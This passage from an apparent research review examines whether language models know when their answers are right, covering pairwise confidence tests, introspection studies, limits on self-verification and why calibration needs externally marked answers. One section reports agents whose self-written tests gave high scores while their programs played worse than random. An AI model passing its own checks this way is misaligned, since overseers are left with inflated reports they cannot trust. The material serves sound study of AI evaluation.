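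The most direct test compares models in pairs. When model A says it can answer a question and model B says it can't, does A do better? For each question the researchers took the difference in confidence (1 if only A said yes, −1 if only B did, 0 if they agreed) and the same difference in correctness, and calculated a rank correlation between the two. The logic is easiest to see with covariances. Writing c for a model's confidence and r for whether it was right,

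cov(c_A − c_B, r_A − r_B) = cov(c_A, r_A) + cov(c_B, r_B) − cov(c_A, r_B) − cov(c_B, r_A)

The positive terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, and the negative terms measure how well it predicts the other model's success. If A's confidence predicts B's results as well as it predicts A's own, and the same holds for B, the positive and negative terms cancel.

The average correlation was close to zero, at 0.037 for factual questions and 0.025 for olympiad maths on a scale from −1 to 1. Both values were higher than chance would produce, but differences in overall ability between models can produce them without any insight into particular questions. In an extreme case, a model that always says it can't answer, and never does, would look very self-aware next to a capable, confident one. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation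 disappeared on every benchmark except competition maths.

They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each yes or no attached to its result. This removes the negative terms in the equation and keeps the positive ones. The correlation was then well above the one in the unshuffled data, again except in competition maths. So the models' confidence tracked their success to some degree, but nearly all of what it tracked was common to both models in a pair.

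### The exception in mathematics

On competition maths, the average pairwise correlation was 0.072, and it persisted between models of equal accuracy. Nearly all of it came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning, and the median correlation for these pairs was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant correlation.

The explanations that the models wrote before their verdicts suggested why. Moran and Whiting used a simple program to flag any explanation with at least three of five signs of a solution in progress, such as numbered steps, words like "substitute" or "simplify", and a length of more than 120 words. When reasoning models were asked whether they could solve a problem, in many cases they solved it on the spot and reported the outcome as confidence.

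Whether this should count against them depends on what the confidence is for. Under Moran and Whiting's definition it is a confound, because the model has already used the ability it was supposed to assess. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* treats the same behaviour as a strength, and a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer has no reason to object to it. But the confidence takes as much computation as the answer, so it is little help in deciding whether to attempt the problem. The lack of any signal between two reasoning models is also harder to explain than Moran and Whiting allow. If both attempt a problem and only one succeeds, that one should be more confident at least some of the time.

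The written explanations contained more information than the verdicts drawn from them. For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting took a representative model (two for the factual questions), asked it the same confidence question 20 times with some randomness, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the share of all the models that had said yes, and with a simple statistical classifier based on surface features of the text, such as hedging words, digits and sentence length. The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting whether the model would be right.

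| Questions and model | Model's own verdict | Share of all models saying yes | Classifier reading the question | Classifier reading the question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Competition maths, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
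| Olympiad maths, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Factual questions, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Factual questions, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Across the six benchmarks, the classifier with access to the explanation beat the model's own verdict on contracts, competition maths and exam questions. It won one of the two factual benchmarks and lost the other. When it read only the question, it still did at least as well as the model on the first three. The group's collective opinion usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own opinion did, as one would expect if every model were making a noisy estimate of the same general difficulty.

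The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier learned from answers already marked right or wrong and the models had no such feedback. The classifier also did little better than chance when trained on factual recall and tested on calculation, or the other way round. The result could even support a more optimistic view, since it shows that a model's text can carry usable signs that its answer is likely to be wrong. On this reading, the model cannot use those signs to judge its answer.

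### Evidence of knowledge that outsiders lack

The best-known reply to the sceptics came before Moran and Whiting's study. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model that can introspect should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model was trained on examples of that behaviour. They asked the model about hypothetical cases, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if it were given a list of animals to continue. They could check the prediction by running the model on the list.

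Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

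In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

These results are good evidence that a model has access to something outsiders lack, but they concern what the model will say. Whether that is true depends on the world, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no direct access to the world. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when they had to predict whether a user's hints or follow-up questions would sway them. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. With longer outputs, such as a film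 review, the models could not beat the simple baseline.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by silently computing its answer and then reading off the relevant property. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would be privileged access, meaning information that the input alone does not supply. They deny that it would be introspection in a strong sense, which they think requires the model to represent its own states as states, not only use them. Silent rehearsal would be enough for an internal epistemology, as defined here, if it carried information about correctness. But it should then also have raised the pairwise correlations that Moran and Whiting measured, and they found no sign of this between models of equal accuracy, except in competition maths. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025)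 raises a different objection, that if two models differ in training data or design, one may predict itself better simply because of those differences.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports, reasoning that a model trained on human writing can produce convincing introspective talk from memory. He borrowed from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by declining a difficult trial. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate performed on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test.

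Many of the 17 models did so to some extent. After controlling for features such as topic, length and rated difficulty, Ackerman found correlations of up to 0.3 between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer. Correctness is only a rough stand-in for confidence, and the correlation reached almost 0.5 where he could use the spread of the model's token probabilities instead. More recent models generally did better. But few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions, and superficial signs of difficulty often influenced the decision as much or more. Some of those signs were misleading, as several models passed on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outperform both its members, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

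Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its earlier answer, which it is not shown, was wrong. It then has to choose a different answer, which requires working out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this version and in a neutral one, where the first answer had been "lost in transmission". Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. For most of them he could not exclude other strategies, such as answering more randomly, but these did not explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

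Ackerman and the sceptics control for slightly different kinds of difficulty. Ackerman's main estimate, available for some of the models, was the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Moran and Whiting's shared scale measures difficulty for language models, which are trained on far more text than any graduate has read and get different questions wrong. A model that could predict which questions language models in general tend to get wrong could pass the Delegate Game and still fail the pairwise test.

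Several newer studies report an advantage for self-knowledge. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, across 11,000 trials on obscure factual questions, a model's confidence was a much better predictor than question difficulty of whether it would decline to answer, and difficulty added almost no predictive power once confidence was known. This shows that the model acted on its confidence, but not that the confidence was correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by a different model that gave the same answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access without special training. Like Binder's experiments, these last two studies mainly concern how a model behaves, and a model could predict its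 behaviour perfectly without knowing which of its beliefs are false.

### What would settle it

Moran and Whiting's null result depends partly on a coarse measure. They asked for yes or no answers because models use numerical scales differently, which is reasonable but makes small effects hard to see. If one model is 95% sure of an answer and another is 60% sure, both say yes, and the difference is lost. The gap of five to seven points that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models would seldom turn a no into a yes. In Moran and Whiting's main analysis, the models also answered only once, with no worked examples in the prompt, although examples had greatly improved P(True) in the earlier work.

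When models find the same questions hard, a test can miss self-knowledge as well as falsely detect it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations (the numbers it computes internally while reading the question) or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models they tested agreed on about 80% of factual questions (both right or both wrong), so how likely one model was to be right was a good guide to the other. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, the model's own activations were better by about 5%. On maths questions, they had no advantage even where the results differed. The factual result suggests that a model's activations contain some information specific to its own correctness,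 but it leaves open whether the model's stated confidence reflects that information.

A decisive experiment would combine the better parts of these designs. It would take two models of equal accuracy and concentrate on questions that only one of them can answer. After equal training on both models' records, each would give a graded confidence in its own answers and in the other's, before any written reasoning. If each model still predicted its own successes better than the other model did, knowledge of general difficulty could not explain the result. A positive result from a version of Binder's second experiment would be even harder to explain that way. This version would train a model so that it gains or loses knowledge of some obscure subjects, give it no feedback on its results, and test whether its confidence changes on those subjects but not on others. A model that knew only which questions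 are generally hard would have no reason to change its confidence.

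## The view that self-evaluation needs an outside check

On the view that self-evaluation needs an outside check, a model cannot determine by itself how far to trust its confidence, even when that confidence reflects something about its errors. The argument is that whatever produced a wrong answer also produces the model's rating of that answer, and its rating of that rating. The case is mostly mathematical, and it supports a narrower conclusion than some advocates draw.

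### How two layers become one number

Suppose a model gives an answer 80% confidence. As in the earlier example of a second layer, it then estimates a 70% chance that such answers are right 90% of the time and a 30% chance that they are right 50% of the time. The weighted average of those two rates is 78%.

A ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right is worth 78 cents to this model. It is worth the same to a model that is certain its answers are right 78% of the time, so for a bet on this answer, one number can replace the two layers. A third layer doesn't change this. If the model thinks its 70% should be either 80% or 60%, with equal probability, the average is still 70% and the answer is still 78% likely to be right.

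In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that this kind of reflection ought to destroy belief. People make mistakes, so they should lower their confidence in a conclusion to allow for their own fallibility. But their estimate of that fallibility could also be mistaken, which calls for a second correction, then a third. Each correction reduces the original confidence until none remains. Hume did not think that people really lose their beliefs this way, and concluded that belief must depend on more than reasoning.

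The argument is wrong to treat an answer as false whenever the judgement behind it is unreliable. In the example, the answer still has a 50% chance of being right if the model is on its weaker ground. Multiplying confidence by, say, 0.9 for each new doubt would leave only 35% of it after ten doubts, but that calculation leaves out the chance that the answer is right anyway. Doubt about an estimate can also go either way, because an 80% that may be too high may also be too low. If a model could foresee that further reflection alone would lower its confidence from 78% to 60%, it should give 60% already. Evidence of unreliability does justify a reduction, here from 80% to 78%, but the same reduction doesn't apply again at every layer.

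The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different worry, raised by the philosophers Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz. Averaging replaces uncertainty about the right confidence with a single precise figure, when it may be more reasonable to stay unsure. Only the average matters for a bet on one answer, but a second layer is still useful for other decisions, where the spread behind the average matters.

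One such decision is whether to look further before acting. If acting on a right answer gains one point, acting on a wrong one loses two, and declining to act scores zero, then acting at 78% confidence gains 0.78 − 0.44 = 0.34 points on average. Sometimes the 78% is an average over two cases, a 70% chance that the model's answer is 90% likely to be right and a 30% chance that it is 50% likely to be right. If the model could first find out which case it was in, it would act in the 90% case, for an average of 0.7 points, and decline in the 50% case. That plan averages 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 points, so looking further is worthwhile if it uses up no more than 0.15 points. A model that is certain of its 78% would gain nothing from this kind of check.

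The spread also determines how fast to update. If someone marks one of the model's answers wrong, the chance that its answers to such questions are 90% reliable drops from 70% to 0.07/0.22, or 32%, and its confidence in the next answer drops to 63%. If the answer is marked right, its confidence in the next one rises to 82%. The model that is certain its reliability is 78% stays at 78% in both cases. The first model's confidence changes either way, but the average change is zero, since 0.78 × 82% + 0.22 × 63% comes to 78%.

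A third layer could be similarly useful if the model's reliability in one subject were evidence about its reliability in others. But the decision to look further and the speed of updating don't improve any answer until the model receives new information, such as a search result or a marked answer.

### When a second check counts as evidence

Checking an answer a second time adds no evidence if the second check merely repeats the first. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that it runs a check that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The check passes 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the answers that pass are right. A second check with the same pass rates, whose errors are independent of the first check's, would pass about 57 of those right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, which raises the figure to 95.5%. If the second check repeats the first,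 it passes the same 72 answers and the figure stays at 87.5%.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the general rule in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass) / (share of wrong answers that pass)

The odds that the answer is correct start at 70/30, or 2.33. The first pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives 7, and an independent second pass gives 21. If the second check only repeats the first, every answer that passed once passes again, whether it is right or wrong, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 7. If the second check copies the first check half of the time and is otherwise independent, the multiplier is 0.95/0.65, or about 1.46, and the confidence should be about 91%.

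A model that counted repeats of the same check as independent evidence would become badly overconfident. After an answer passed ten times, the model would assign odds of more than 100,000 to one that the answer was right, but such answers would still be right only 87.5% of the time.

Aksu derives a limit for stacks of checks from the data-processing inequality, which also implies that higher levels of self-evaluation cannot create information about correctness. If every check uses the same evidence, no combination of them can give a more reliable verdict than the best possible use of that evidence.

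Majority votes among a model's own samples are limited for the same reason. For example, a model's samples might be right 90% of the time on four-fifths of a set of two-choice questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest because of a misconception. A single sample is right 78% of the time overall. As the number of samples grows, the majority becomes right on almost all of the first group and wrong on almost all of the second, so accuracy levels off at 80%. Aksu proves that the error rate of such a vote approaches the share of cases in which the voters are worse than chance. He also calculates that when voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a vote of a thousand is no steadier than one of about ten independent voters.

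These limits assume a reasoner that makes the best possible use of its evidence, and real models do not. Anyone who knows the definition of π has enough information to work out its 87,653rd digit, but few people could name it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty and distinguishes it from empirical uncertainty, such as not having seen how a coin landed. Thought alone can reduce logical uncertainty but not empirical uncertainty. A model that confirms a long division by multiplying back gains no new information in the technical sense, but it has good reason to be more confident.

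Self-evaluation can improve confidence in a calculation, but only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the errors in the answer. Multiplying back is a good check on a division because a slip in the division is unlikely to recur in the multiplication, whereas rereading the division may reproduce the slip. Experiments are needed to show how far repeated self-review achieves this independence in practice. For a half-remembered date, a model may have no other way to reach the answer, and then only a search can settle it.

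### Blind spots and tests that a system writes for itself

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, put a limit on any test that works only from what the system itself can see. They consider an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites a program and must decide whether to accept each new version. The agent makes one kind of error by rejecting a sound version and another by accepting a worse one. If α and β are the rates of these two errors, then

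α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the agent's evidence separates the two cases. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event the agent can observe. For the proof, suppose a rule accepts sound versions with probability a and worse ones with probability b. Then α = 1 − a and β = b, so the errors add up to 1 − (a − b), and a − b cannot exceed TV.

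In the example of the 100 answers, the check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so TV is 0.6 if its verdict is the only evidence. A rule for accepting answers can lower one error rate by raising the other, but the two must add up to at least 40%. If TV were zero, they would add up to at least 100%, as they do with blind guessing. Guo and colleagues stress that the limit is conditional. Self-testing can work well where a system's own evidence separates the cases well, and the limit does not show that this evidence is always poor.

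They also ran an experiment in which the evidence turned out to be poor. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari video games, along with the tests that graded those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. The researchers scored the final programs on a hidden evaluation whose game dynamics differed from those the models could see. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than random moves would have. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in every game, but its Pong program got the lowest possible score on the hidden evaluation.

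The researchers then added an outside check, a fixed hidden test that compared each new program with the current one and returned only "accept" or "reject". In the game Breakout, this at least doubled the final score for four of five models, compared with a similar check that used the model's own tests. But in a smaller comparison that gave each method the same number of attempts, the average score was 15.4 with the outside check, 13.9 with the model's own tests and 7.7 with no check. Most of the gain in that comparison came from refusing to replace a program that worked, and the models' own tests were often good enough for that.

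A system may also fail to notice that there is anything to test. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, models a system's perception as a way of sorting inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Anything the system computes, including a report about itself, depends only on which group the input falls into. For example, if a model has merged two chemists who share a surname, it will give the same answer about either of them, with the same confidence and the same rating of that confidence. Mahran concludes that self-assessment cannot reveal such a confusion if the model meets the two cases separately. A prompt that mentions both chemists is a new input and might expose it. A second observer helps if it can distinguish some pair of cases that the model merges.

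*Grading the Graders* (2026) similarly argues that a verifier cannot detect its own blind spot, whether or not it is part of the model it checks, and that neither more data nor denser sampling removes the blind spot. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that when a model trains on a verifier's feedback, the errors the verifier misses will persist unless outside labels cover them. The prediction remains theoretical because the researchers could not run such a training loop with real models at full scale.

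*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* also gives a reason why an independent verifier may not be enough if it can't reliably tell right answers from subtly wrong ones. A strong model's remaining errors tend to be subtle, so a weaker verifier will miss many of them even if it doesn't share the model's mistakes. In the odds formula, a pass from a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 85% of subtly wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.06.

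### Why calibration needs marked answers

The argument against relying on self-evaluation is most general when applied to calibration itself. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) gives a short proof that no method can reliably estimate a model's calibration error without knowing which of its answers are right.

A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero if 90% of its answers are right, and 0.9 if all of them are wrong. Everything the model writes or computes is the same in both cases, including its reasoning, its repeated samples and its ratings of its own ratings. A method that uses only this information must therefore give the same estimate of calibration error in both. An estimate of 0.45 is off by 0.45 in each case, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. As confidence approaches 100%, the unavoidable error approaches one half, which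 is the bound that Wang states. The second case in the printed proof would need accuracy above 100%, but the argument works if that case is replaced with one in which all the confident answers are wrong.

Extra computation doesn't help, because it produces the same output in both worlds. A second model acting as judge doesn't help either if it sees only the questions and answers and gives the same verdicts in both worlds. Knowing the first model's weights doesn't help unless that knowledge narrows down what its errors could be. Calibration is a relation between a model and the world, so inspecting only the model is not enough to establish it.

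The proof concerns the worst case. Few people would take the second world seriously for a model that has done well on exams for years, because past results make some worlds far more plausible than others. But those results come from marking the model's answers, so relying on them means relying on an outside check. Without marked answers, it is also hard to guess how overconfident a real model is. In Wang's tests on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam, Llama 3.1 405B had an average confidence of 96%, but checking its answers against the answer key showed that 84% were correct.

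Wang applies the same bound to methods that look for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Because these methods use no labels, Wang writes that self-reported hallucination rates have "zero information-theoretic content". This claim is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof only rules out a guaranteed estimate of how often the model is wrong. A signal that is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones is still possible.

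Wang's own data contain such a signal. On MMLU, the three models' confidence rose with their accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. A detector that flagged low-confidence answers would therefore have caught errors at a better rate than chance, without using labels while it ran. Labels are needed to show that the detector works and how many errors it misses. Someone who has tested a detector on labelled answers can keep using it on similar questions without labelling every new answer.

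Wang also reports that confidence usually did not predict the size of the calibration gap, in 80% of cases according to the abstract and 89% according to a later section. This is weak support for the theorem because the correlations compare bins of answers, and some tests seem to have had very few bins. One correlation, −0.50, has a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give. A test with so few points would usually miss even a fairly strong relationship.

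### What outside evidence can correct

Once marked answers are available, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has a rule for using them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives step by step. The rule treats a person's confidence like the reading on a thermometer. If a thermometer reads 90 whenever the temperature is 80, a reading of 90 is a good reason to believe that it is 80. The equivalent for beliefs is the calibration curve:

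PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here P(q) is one's confidence in a claim q, and PR is an objective probability. The curve gives the probability y that q is true when one's confidence in it is x. If one knows that one's confidence is x and that the curve's value at x is y, one can infer that the objective probability of q is y. By a widely accepted principle, one's confidence in a claim should match what one takes its objective probability to be, so one's confidence should change from x to y.

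This is the correction from 90% to 80% already made for the first model in the worked example of 100 answers. The original rating still matters because it determines which point on the curve applies. The rule can also raise confidence, whereas Hume's corrections only lowered it. If a model's answers at 60% confidence turned out to be right 75% of the time, its confidence should be 75%.

The curve describes the original ratings, so one should apply it only once. The new 80% comes from a different procedure. If the curve put the accuracy of original 80% ratings at 72%, a second correction would lower the confidence to 72% for no reason, and a third might lower it further. Repeated self-corrections could produce Hume's decline in this way.

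A full curve takes many marked answers to draw, so engineers often fit something simpler. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number T:

ln(new / (1 − new)) = ln(old / (1 − old)) / T

A T above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. The best T is the one that makes the marked results most probable. For the 100 answers, it is about 1.54, which turns 90% into 81% and 60% into 57%. The true frequencies are 80% and 60%, so the correction reduces the ECE from 0.05 to about 0.02 but introduces a small error in the 60% ratings, which were already accurate.

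Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than trying to attach the right probability to each answer. To reach 90% using 99 multiple-choice questions whose answers are known, a researcher records the probability that the model gave to the right option on each question and finds the 90th highest. If it is 0.15, the set for each new question contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

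The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the model is, provided the new question is drawn from the same source as the 99 marked ones. The probability the model gives to the new question's right option is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90 and clearing the threshold. A model with poor probabilities ends up with large sets, which may include nearly every option. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the sets could contain the right answer 98% of the time on easy questions and 70% of the time on hard ones.

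The number of labels needed depends on the task. Conformal prediction at 90% coverage needs at least nine labeled questions before it can exclude any answer option. With 99, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, and with 999, within about one point.

Measuring calibration error takes many more. Using few bins can hide errors, as in the earlier example, while with many bins each one has too few answers for a precise estimate. Wang shows that the best compromise requires roughly

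m = Lε / δ³

marked answers, where ε is the model's error rate, δ is the precision wanted, and L is a limit on how sharply the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. An evaluator who can choose which confidence levels to sample from needs only about ε/δ². The table gives both figures for a model that is wrong 10% of the time, with L set to 1. They leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

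| Precision of the calibration error | Marked answers, taken as they come | Marked answers, chosen by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 12,500 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The check requires more marked answers as models improve. A calibration error of 0.05 is minor in a model that is wrong 30% of the time, but a model that is wrong 1% of the time requires precision closer to 0.01. If δ shrinks in proportion to ε, the first formula becomes L/ε², so a model with a tenth of the errors requires a hundred times as many marked answers.

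Fitting a temperature needs fewer labels because it involves only one unknown, and its error falls with the square root of the number of labels instead of the cube root. In one example with 10,000 labels, Wang describes the advantage as twentyfold, but the formulas in the same passage imply that the error would be only about 1.7 times smaller. The advantage also depends on a single number being enough to describe the model's miscalibration, which wasn't quite true even for the 100 answers.

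All of these corrections assume that new questions resemble the marked ones. A correction fitted to 10,000 exam questions is not guaranteed to work for legal advice, and neither a temperature nor a conformal threshold shows when the questions have changed. The people who mark answers also make mistakes. Their labels help because most of their mistakes differ from the model's, but when they share a misconception with the model, they will mark its wrong answer as correct.

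### A reasoner that learns to trust itself

The logical inductor, a reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, is the best counterexample to the idea that self-trust must be circular. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It learns what its own beliefs are and learns to trust its future ones, without a separate layer for each level of reflection.

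The definition of a logical inductor relies on an imaginary stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price. If the probability is 80%, anyone may buy or sell the share at 80 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a trader as a strategy for buying and selling in response to each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, and the paper proves that an algorithm can generate such a sequence for any theorem prover.

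Many forms of good reasoning follow from this condition. Suppose the reasoner kept giving 80% to an easily recognised series of statements, of which only 60% turned out to be true. A trader could sell each share for 80 cents, pay out 60 cents on average and keep the difference. Since no trader can do this forever, the prices must eventually match the frequencies. If the late digits of π are too hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. It also cannot keep changing its mind about a statement forever, because a trader could then profit by buying whenever the price was low and selling whenever it was high.

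The market also prices the reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs. "Tomorrow's price for this statement will be above 70 cents" is itself a statement with a price, and traders can profit if that price is wrong. As a result, the reasoner trusts its future self. If it supposes that its future self will give a statement more than 70%, then on that supposition it gives the statement at least about 70% now. It also doesn't expect its probabilities to drift in a predictable direction, so they don't keep shrinking with each round of self-checking, as they would in Hume's regress.

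A logical inductor still depends on an outside check. Traders make or lose money according to which statements the theorem prover has settled. If the prover never produced a theorem, a trader who had sold overpriced shares in false statements could never show a profit, and the prices could stay wrong. But the result shows that slow and incomplete outside evidence can be enough. The inductor learns patterns from statements already settled and uses them to judge others long before the prover reaches them.

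The prover could run on the same computer as the reasoner and still count as an outside check, because its verdicts don't depend on the prices it is used to test. A language model has this kind of evidence when it sends its proofs to a proof checker or runs its code against tests that someone else wrote. Settling historical and scientific facts requires observation instead.

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has no way to choose which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. There is also no proof that training a language model produces anything that meets the logical induction criterion.

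The researcher Abram Demski has considered what a system would need in order to judge its thoughts by the whole process that produced them. The easiest design adds a separate level to oversee the rest, but nothing oversees that level, and adding another above it repeats the problem. Demski would prefer a system whose standards of judgement are also open to revision. He doesn't think this is impossibly hard, but he sees no obvious way for such a system to update its beliefs.

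Each hypothesis in such a system would include claims about the world and about how to evaluate hypotheses, including itself. A new observation would favour the hypotheses that predicted it, as in ordinary probability theory, but it would also change the standing of every hypothesis that those hypotheses support or reject. It is unclear whether any consistent rule could govern both effects. Suppose that each of two rival hypotheses implies that it is reliable and the other is not. Whichever one the system trusts first will confirm that choice. Only a result that neither hypothesis controls, such as a marked answer, gives the system an independent reason to switch.

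## The view that calibration follows what training rewards

Developers can use marked answers during training as well as to correct a model's confidence afterwards. On the incentive view, a model's confidence matches its accuracy to the extent that training rewarded the match. People who hold this view expect pre-training to produce well-calibrated probabilities, because text prediction rewards calibration, and later training to cause overconfidence if it rewards only right answers. If they are right, overconfidence is little evidence of how well a model can estimate its own accuracy, and a different reward should remove most of it.

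### Why predicting text favours calibration

For each token, pre-training penalises a model by −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model puts 70% on its preferred answer across many questions, but the text continues with that answer only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, the average penalty is

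−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model put 60% on the answer instead, the penalty would be 0.673. Training adjusts the model to lower this penalty, so it should close such gaps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the argument. If the probabilities of all texts above a likelihood threshold are scaled up or down together, the slope of the loss equals the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the data. When the loss is at a minimum, the slope is zero, and so is the gap. This result is weaker than a low ECE because it covers only one likelihood threshold.

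Calibrated probabilities for text do not guarantee calibrated confidence in answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why the first might still lead to the second. They sample 50 answers to each question and measure the model's confidence by how many agree in meaning. They prove that this confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if the model's loss cannot be lowered by raising or lowering the probability of every wording of the top answer together, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. They then assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

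A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings, it has to change the probabilities of its first token. To do that, it must already be able to estimate how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict good calibration for models that have only been pre-trained and that answer directly. They predict that calibration may fail after reinforcement learning, or when a model has to reason its way to an answer it could not foresee.

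More than 650 experiments supported these predictions. They tested models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on maths problems and factual questions at two levels of difficulty. Nearly all the pre-trained models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated, although Kadavath and colleagues had seen calibration improve with size on multiple-choice questions.

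When the same pre-trained models reasoned step by step about maths, they became underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Their training had not changed, so incentives cannot fully explain calibration. The model must also be able to predict its answer. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. Among Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, those whose answers the add-on predicted well were also better calibrated.

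The add-on needs no marked answers. This is consistent with Wang's proof that nobody can reliably estimate calibration error without them, because the theory assumes that the questions resemble the training text, which has already served as the outside check. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about common misconceptions. Two of the three steps in their argument also rest on proofs of weaker claims. The theory covers only sampling agreement, not written confidence, because pre-training rewards a written "90%" for matching what people write, regardless of the model's accuracy.

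### How post-training can undo it

Reinforcement learning often gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model gives A in a share s of its attempts, its average reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This is highest when s is 1. A fully trained model would answer A every time, so its sampling agreement would be 100% on an answer that is right 60% of the time. Training it to predict text would have kept s at 60%.

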